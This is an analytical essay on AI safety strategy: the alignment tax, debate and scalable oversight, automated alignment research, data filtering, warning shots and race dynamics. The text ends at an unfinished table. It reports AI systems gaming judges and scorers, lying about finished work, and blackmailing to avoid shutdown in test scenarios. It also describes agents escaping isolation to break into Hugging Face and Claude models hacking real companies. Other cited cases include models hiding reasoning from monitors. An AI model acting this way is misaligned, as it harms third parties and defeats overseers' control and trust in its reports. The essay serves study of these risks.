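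Tests like AISI's would better show whether AI favors attack or defense if they gave both sides the same model and varied how much each could spend. If defenders could reliably stop an attack for less than the attacker spent on it, that would be strong evidence that AI favors defense. AISI plans to separate attacks that start outside Zero Energy from those that start inside, which will correct for the setup error but won't add an active defender.

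Outside the laboratory, total losses from hacking are a better guide to whether AI favors attack or defense than the number of attempts, which could rise simply because attempts have become cheaper. Losses would have to stay low for several years, and across several generations of models, to show that a shift toward defense was lasting. The price criminals pay for a working exploit would also be useful evidence. If it rose while AI kept getting cheaper, flaws would probably be getting harder to find.

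These measures may give different results for different defenders. A large AI developer can update its computers within hours and afford to have the best models search its code for vulnerabilities, so its weights could become harder to steal while hospitals and small companies became easier to attack. That would help careful developers keep their lead, but it would leave a misaligned AI plenty of badly protected computers to take over, even if it could never break into the developers' own.

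## An alignment method that scales and that others would adopt

Better defenses limit the damage that other people's AI can do. A good enough alignment method would prevent some of that damage, but only if careless developers used it too. The method would have to keep working as models became more capable, and developers would need a way to check that it had worked. It would also have to be cheap or useful enough for a company that cares little about safety to choose it.

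To see how much adoption matters, suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If none uses the method, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If all but three adopt it and it works perfectly, the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The table also shows a method that removes only 90% of a developer's risk.

| Developers that adopt the method | Risk if the method is perfect | Risk if it removes 90% |
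|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 43% |
| 17 | 14% | 21% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% |

The weaker method does more good when 20 developers use it than the perfect one does when 17 do, so making a decent method easy to adopt can do more good than perfecting one that a few developers ignore. These figures leave out the risk that the method has a hidden flaw, which everyone using it would share.

### The alignment tax and who will pay it

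Karnofsky's example of a 10% alignment tax counted only extra effort, but safety training can also make a model perform worse. Askell and colleagues first studied this effect in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so a fall from 80% to 77% is a tax of three points, and a rise counts as zero.

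The size of the tax varies. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that developers can recover some of the lost performance, and that the tax is sometimes negative, meaning that safety training improves the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Even if the training that corrects a model's failures took no computing time, much of the work would remain, because a developer also has to find the failures and check that the corrections worked. In the experiments in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, not counting the time needed to find the failures.

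A self-interested developer adopts a method if

value of reliability + legal protection + reputation > alignment tax

Suppose a new model will earn a company $50 million a week. A safety method adds $20 million to the cost of training, delays the release by two weeks, and makes the model slightly worse, which loses $26 million in sales. The total cost, or alignment tax, is $146 million. If the company expects the method to bring in $110 million, with $60 million from greater reliability and $50 million from fewer lawsuits and a better reputation, it won't use the method. If researchers find a way to cut the delay to one week, the tax falls to $96 million and the company will use it.

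When deciding whether to adopt an alignment method, a company will weigh the risk of a catastrophe only if it believes one is possible and expects to bear the losses. A company that dismisses the risk will adopt the method only for its ordinary benefits or because a law requires it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a technique that is easy to add to their existing training process and reduces general capability only slightly.

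### Helping weaker judges supervise stronger models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works badly once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this by giving a weaker judge, either a person or an AI, enough help to supervise a stronger model. In debate, a version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue about an answer, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Debate relies on the assumption that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best way to win.

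Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge was a weaker Gemini model that didn't have the correct answers. When the model was trained without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or used a similar trick. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

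Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, a copy of the same model, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without an answer key can't see when a model starts to get worse, so it can't rely on stopping training at the right moment.

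The critic learned to cheat as well. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply helped the judge, but both models still used tricks. Debate also needs more training steps than the simpler method.

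A single critique takes less compute than a full debate and may be enough for some purposes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, without further rounds of argument. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train models this way, so a single critique might not work against a model that was learning to beat it.

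People can benefit from debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, which is far too often for deciding whether a powerful model is safe.

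Much stronger models would probably require a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain fails if any link fails, so if each link succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds only about 35% of the time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play games that imitate oversight, and measured the gap between them in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. A 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in 11. They estimated that overseeing a system 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding malicious code and keeping an AI from escaping a fictional company. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

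These were simplified games with older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The debate experiments also used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Nobody has shown that debate works when the question is whether a model has hidden aims.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

If AI could do alignment research well, it would make safety cheaper and help it keep pace with capabilities. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the agents closed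 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

But the agents had worked with small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they used the method badly, and that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well by choosing it, without solving the research problem.

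A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August), had broader results. Its agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and closed 26 to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

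The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' results were the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning method used only about 2,000 training examples. This is the most encouraging result so far for adoption, because Anthropic has published the software and even a careless developer could afford to use it.

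But Sonnet 5 had tests that showed whether it was succeeding. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more cautiously titled version of the August study, warns that the results may not extend to research that people find hard to check. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and future models may hide such attempts better.

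*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even without intending to deceive them. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Current models already make false claims about their work. GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases when OpenAI tested it on impossible programming tasks.

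Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, also warn about combining many studies that share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a model's hidden aims. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory and so miss the aims, the chance that they all miss them is at least 5%. AI can produce a hundred more studies overnight, but they won't help if they rely on that theory too.

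### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

No list of rules can cover every situation, so a model that understood the reasons for its rules might behave better in situations nobody foresaw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional scenarios in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

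Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in scenarios similar to the test. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These looked much less like the test, but they reduced misbehavior to about 1% with 1/28 of the training text the earlier kind had needed.

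In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training was also meant to make the models less harmful.

The method needs little training text, but the quality of that text matters a great deal. In the final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. A careless developer could copy the method without this step and still believe its model was safe.

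Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence of how the method scales. They also don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. Companies still have many failures to fix. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that, in tests, sabotaged code and helped with fraud.

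### Safeguards that stay in open weights

Most alignment methods depend on the developer controlling the finished model. When the weights are open, users can undo refusal training and get at the dangerous knowledge the model still has. Keeping that knowledge out of the training data is a more durable safeguard.

In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

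That is a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. That would have cost around $120 at 2021 prices, and a larger model would cost more, roughly in proportion to its size. An attacker's main obstacle is finding the right text and knowing how to train on it.

Filtering also has gaps that more thorough filtering wouldn't close. The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a web search, and a very capable model might work out missing facts from the biology it does know. Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, and it doesn't change a model's aims. Its best use is probably to keep open-weight models from giving novices knowledge they couldn't easily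 find elsewhere.

Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training. A developer could delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved scientists. This would lower the alignment tax, since the developer wouldn't have to give up the knowledge entirely.

### Whether one insight could be enough

Boaz Barak doubts that any single method will meet all these requirements. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that AI safety, like computer security, needs many layers of protection, and that developers have to build some of them years in advance. Even a known problem can take a long time to fix. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a common cryptographic method, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

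Barak also doubts that an AI scientist will solve alignment in time. He expects AI to improve unevenly, so companies will already be using it in many dangerous settings by the time it can do expert safety research without help. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety throughout, instead of counting on a later burst of automated research.

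Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that AI can run huge numbers of experiments to test and improve oversight methods, including those people would use to check AI's later research. Automated research could then be useful even if it never produced a brilliant idea.

A commenter on Barak's essay cited evidence that simple methods can work surprisingly well. In one experiment, training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it about as harmless as training it on many specific principles. Barak replied that he also wants models to care about people, but that they should follow clear instructions first and turn to broad principles where the instructions leave gaps.

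The results from 2026 mostly fit Barak's view. The agents in the August study generally refined published techniques, and Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by combining several kinds of training. A combination is harder to get others to adopt, because a careless company might use a cheap set of training examples but skip the monitoring and security that the other parts require.

### Aligning a model to a harmful purpose

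These methods work just as well for a developer that wants to do harm. Barak acknowledges that someone could write instructions telling an AI to do as much harm as possible. A malicious developer could replace Claude's constitution with a document that praises cruelty, or give automated researchers tests that reward it.

Suppose one of the 20 developers is malicious and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with an unreliable AI, or 30% with one that does what it is told. The other 19 each have a 5% chance, as before. Without an alignment method, the total risk is about 70%. If all 20 adopt a perfect method, the risk falls to 30%, all of it from the malicious developer. Publishing the method is clearly worthwhile in this example, but sharing it with everyone except the malicious developer would be better still, because the risk would then be 20%.

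Barak would rely on the greater computing power of well-behaved AIs to contain such a system. One commenter replied that advanced AI may produce many lethal technologies within a few years, and that defenders would have to stop every one. If there were ten and defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only about 60% of the time. Barak answered that he isn't promising a good outcome. He thinks the well-behaved AIs' advantage would have to be overwhelming, more like that of the United States over North Korea than over Russia.

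## What a decisive demonstration of danger would do

Careless developers might adopt safer methods, or stop building, if they saw clear evidence that powerful AI is dangerous. People who hope for this often speak of a warning shot, meaning an incident that makes incautious developers and governments cautious before a catastrophe happens. The hope depends on four steps:

1. The danger shows itself while people can still contain it.
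2. The evidence is hard to explain away.
3. The people who decide what to build, and under what rules, believe it.
4. They respond with restraint.

If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 24% of the time. But there may be more than one warning. Suppose each serious incident has a 24% chance of bringing restraint and a 5% chance of being the catastrophe itself. If incidents continue until one of these happens, restraint comes first about 83% of the time. If only 5% of incidents bring restraint, restraint and catastrophe are equally likely to come first. The odds of restraint coming first would probably fall over time, because more capable models can do more damage and people get used to incidents that end well.

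### Where the sequence can fail

Because of Karnofsky's King Lear problem, early warnings come mostly from models that don't hide their aims, or that hide them badly. If the warnings stopped, that wouldn't prove that developers had fixed the problem.

Researchers can test for the danger by giving a model a chance to do harm in a staged setting. But the setting has to be staged to be safe, so a skeptic can argue that the model was only playing along. A real accident avoids that objection, but it usually involves a human mistake, such as a badly configured computer, which the skeptic can blame instead.

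A developer that accepts the evidence of danger may still continue because it expects its rivals to. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms for using Claude, and the department cut its use of the model. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. A government that sees a model break into well-defended computers may decide that it needs such a model before its enemies have one. Danger to other people will not deter a malicious developer either.

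### What past warnings achieved

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. A bill to tighten American drug law had stalled in Congress, but it passed within months of the story becoming widely known in 1962. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it.

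The thalidomide warning worked because the injuries were unusual enough for doctors to trace them to one drug, and because the United States already had an agency that could keep it off the market. The new law also applied to every company that sold drugs in the country, so no company fell behind its rivals by obeying it. AI developers, however, compete across borders, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Even the thalidomide warning came only after the drug had injured thousands of children in other countries.

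The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 left no doubt about the weapon's power, and it sped up the race to build more. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee to accelerate the Soviet bomb project, which tested its first weapon in 1949. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came only in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war.

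Evidence of misalignment should deter rivals from building similar AI more than Hiroshima deterred other countries from building nuclear weapons, because misaligned AI endangers its owner too, while a bomb does what its owner intends. But this holds only if rivals think their own AI might have the same fault. A rival that trusts its own engineers may pay attention only to what the AI can do.

### The Hugging Face incident

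In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could reach a server that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave messages for one another there.

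Agents had been doing this in training since May. OpenAI unknowingly erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but the agents had made another by July 8. They used security flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they found login details that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Within days, they were running their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

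Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden answers without solving the tasks. They spent much of the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

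That effort was pointless. The agents had read in a published paper that the scorer would check how they got each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Impossible tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The incident showed that agents with separate tasks can pool their work, get around controls meant to isolate them, and attack a real company for days without anyone telling them to. The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score, so the incident didn't show an AI trying to take power. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they tampered with records to fool the scorer. Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

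The incident is also weak evidence about models that customers use. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigators didn't check these claims, because their agreement with OpenAI left out how well safeguards work.

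OpenAI monitored many of its training runs, but it hadn't turned monitoring on for this test. One of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, about eight weeks before a security alert on July 19 led the company to discover the full story. By the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The danger was visible while people could still contain it, but the company missed the early signs.

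### Break-ins by Claude and other models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The company found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. In all four, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

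| Model | What it did | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed |
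| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Misread the evidence, but stopped once it recognized that the systems were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No worse than the other cases, on a first look |

Anthropic initially considered the first three cases closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize a real system.

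Anthropic concluded that its models had been misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic did not find that they had tried to hide evidence or had any goal beyond the assigned task.

This analysis partly answers the objection that human error was to blame. The configuration mistake explains how Claude reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking despite signs that its targets were real. Anthropic also says proper isolation would have prevented all four cases, so human error and the model's behavior both contributed. The company was judging its own product, but it has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate independently.

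Two of Anthropic's findings suggest that later warnings will be harder to detect. Its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the test can't show how often they would attack real systems.

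In a case reported by Britain's AISI, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

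Axios also reports that Meta's models escaped isolation in internal tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems too, The Indian Express reported. Similar cases at four companies are hard to blame on one company's mistakes. But the best-documented cases come from tests in which models were asked to hack something with their usual safeguards off, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would behave doing ordinary office work.

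### How people explained the incidents

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of containment. His article *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. That is good advice for preventing the next incident, but it is less reassuring as models improve. OpenAI had tested its isolation system, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about.

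Other observers were more dismissive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting about three break-ins. A company can gain from making its product sound powerful, which is a good reason to want outside investigations. But marketing can't explain the Hugging Face incident, because the victim disclosed the attack before anyone knew OpenAI's agents were behind it.

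In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects to describing software as if it were a person because he thinks this hides important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, and describes another in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about it for months before the public did.

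Even the victim of a serious AI incident may not see it as a reason to slow down. After the breach at his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That could mean spreading powerful models more widely, the opposite of what people who hope for a warning shot usually want.

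### Changed words and changed conduct

Washington has paid more attention to the danger since the incidents. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the danger "hardly registers in the White House and Congress." On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI," where Chris Painter testified about AI agent incidents (Painter, 2026). Companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

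A hearing shows that some senators wanted to discuss the subject, but it doesn't show what most officials or voters believe. Polls that asked the same questions before and after July would be better evidence. The incidents also don't fully explain the change in tone, since Amodei was already calling for binding regulation in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

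OpenAI's conduct changed the most clearly. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures delayed research and cost a lot of money. OpenAI took them partly because of the hacking ability of its next model, Astra.

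Anthropic said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

But they kept releasing models. At the start of September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost and unnecessary refusals. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

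Outsiders have also gained more access. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

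All these changes are voluntary and come from companies that already talked about the danger. The argument for a warning shot is mainly about developers that don't talk about it. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 the month after the Hugging Face attack and still published the model's weights, though with more precautions than before.

### What staff at the leading companies believe

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer think their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

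If that is accurate, the first step is becoming less likely to succeed, because researchers caught much of the misbehavior in July by reading what the agents wrote. But these accounts are anonymous and include no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the models did this or how the researchers knew.

Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to keep the best models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," and the Hugging Face incident supports this, since the main model involved was internal.

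Two dozen people can't show what most of the staff at two large companies believe, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of all staff, repeated every few months, would be more informative. But Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gave a similar account under his own name. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Several employees who spoke to Axios, by contrast, thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both accounts could be true if Marks was thinking of senior researchers.

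Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right, better evidence of danger won't stop a company whose staff are already worried unless it also persuades the company's rivals, or a government that could restrain all of them.

### What would count as decisive, and for whom

How strong the evidence must be depends on what people believed beforehand and how much risk they will accept. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, a developer deployed its AI if it thought the risk of catastrophe was below 10%, while society should have accepted only 0.3%. Suppose the developer initially puts the risk at 0.1%. To raise its estimate to 10%, it needs evidence that is 111 times as likely to appear if its AI would cause a catastrophe as if it wouldn't. A government that starts with the same estimate but applies society's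 0.3% limit needs evidence that is only three times as likely.

An incident can justify new rules without persuading a careless company to stop. The break-ins of 2026 could easily have happened with models that would never cause a catastrophe, so they are probably far from decisive for a developer that doubts the danger. They may be enough for a government to act, because it can require companies to isolate and monitor a model without first settling whether the model has hidden aims.

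To persuade a doubtful developer, the evidence has to be harder to dismiss. A model would have to seek power or avoid oversight for reasons unrelated to its assigned task, with its ordinary safeguards on, while apparently believing the situation was real. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the behavior in several companies' models, preferably including the doubter's own. Even this wouldn't stop a malicious developer that thought it could keep control of its AI.

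METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, argues in a personal capacity that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from faster AI could help set standards, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job.

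Investigators need access to models well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's agents left their first message on May 12 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, so a quarterly report could have come too late. GovAI also recommends clear procedures for raising urgent concerns, which would matter more in a case like this.

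Public evidence of this kind would mostly help with the second and third steps, by making incidents harder to explain away and letting officials and rival developers examine the details themselves. It can't expose aims that a model hides well, and it doesn't give a company that fears its rivals a reason to slow down alone.

The quality of the evidence also depends on the investigators' access and independence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Publishing the evidence partly answers the concern about independence, because other scientists can check METR's reasoning, but it doesn't give METR more authority. A careless developer can refuse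 to let investigators in, and only a government could compel it to admit them.

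## Agreements to slow down, and how they could be enforced

Even developers who accept the evidence of danger have a reason not to slow down alone. If a company that is two months ahead stops for six, its nearest rival takes the lead and the frontier is delayed by only about two months. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Nobody yet has a way to control the pace of the whole industry, so the signers, who include Pachocki and Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask for an immediate one.

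### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition leads developers to take risks. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

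Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

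*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of a disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

If teams know only their own skill, the less skilled ones take more risk. A team with skill *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is how strongly each team dislikes another team winning. If everyone's skill is public, only the gap *Δ* between the two best teams matters, and the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, with the same maximum.

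The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. When *μ* is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When *μ* is 4, skill matters four times as much.

| Situation | Nobody's skill is known | Teams know their own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
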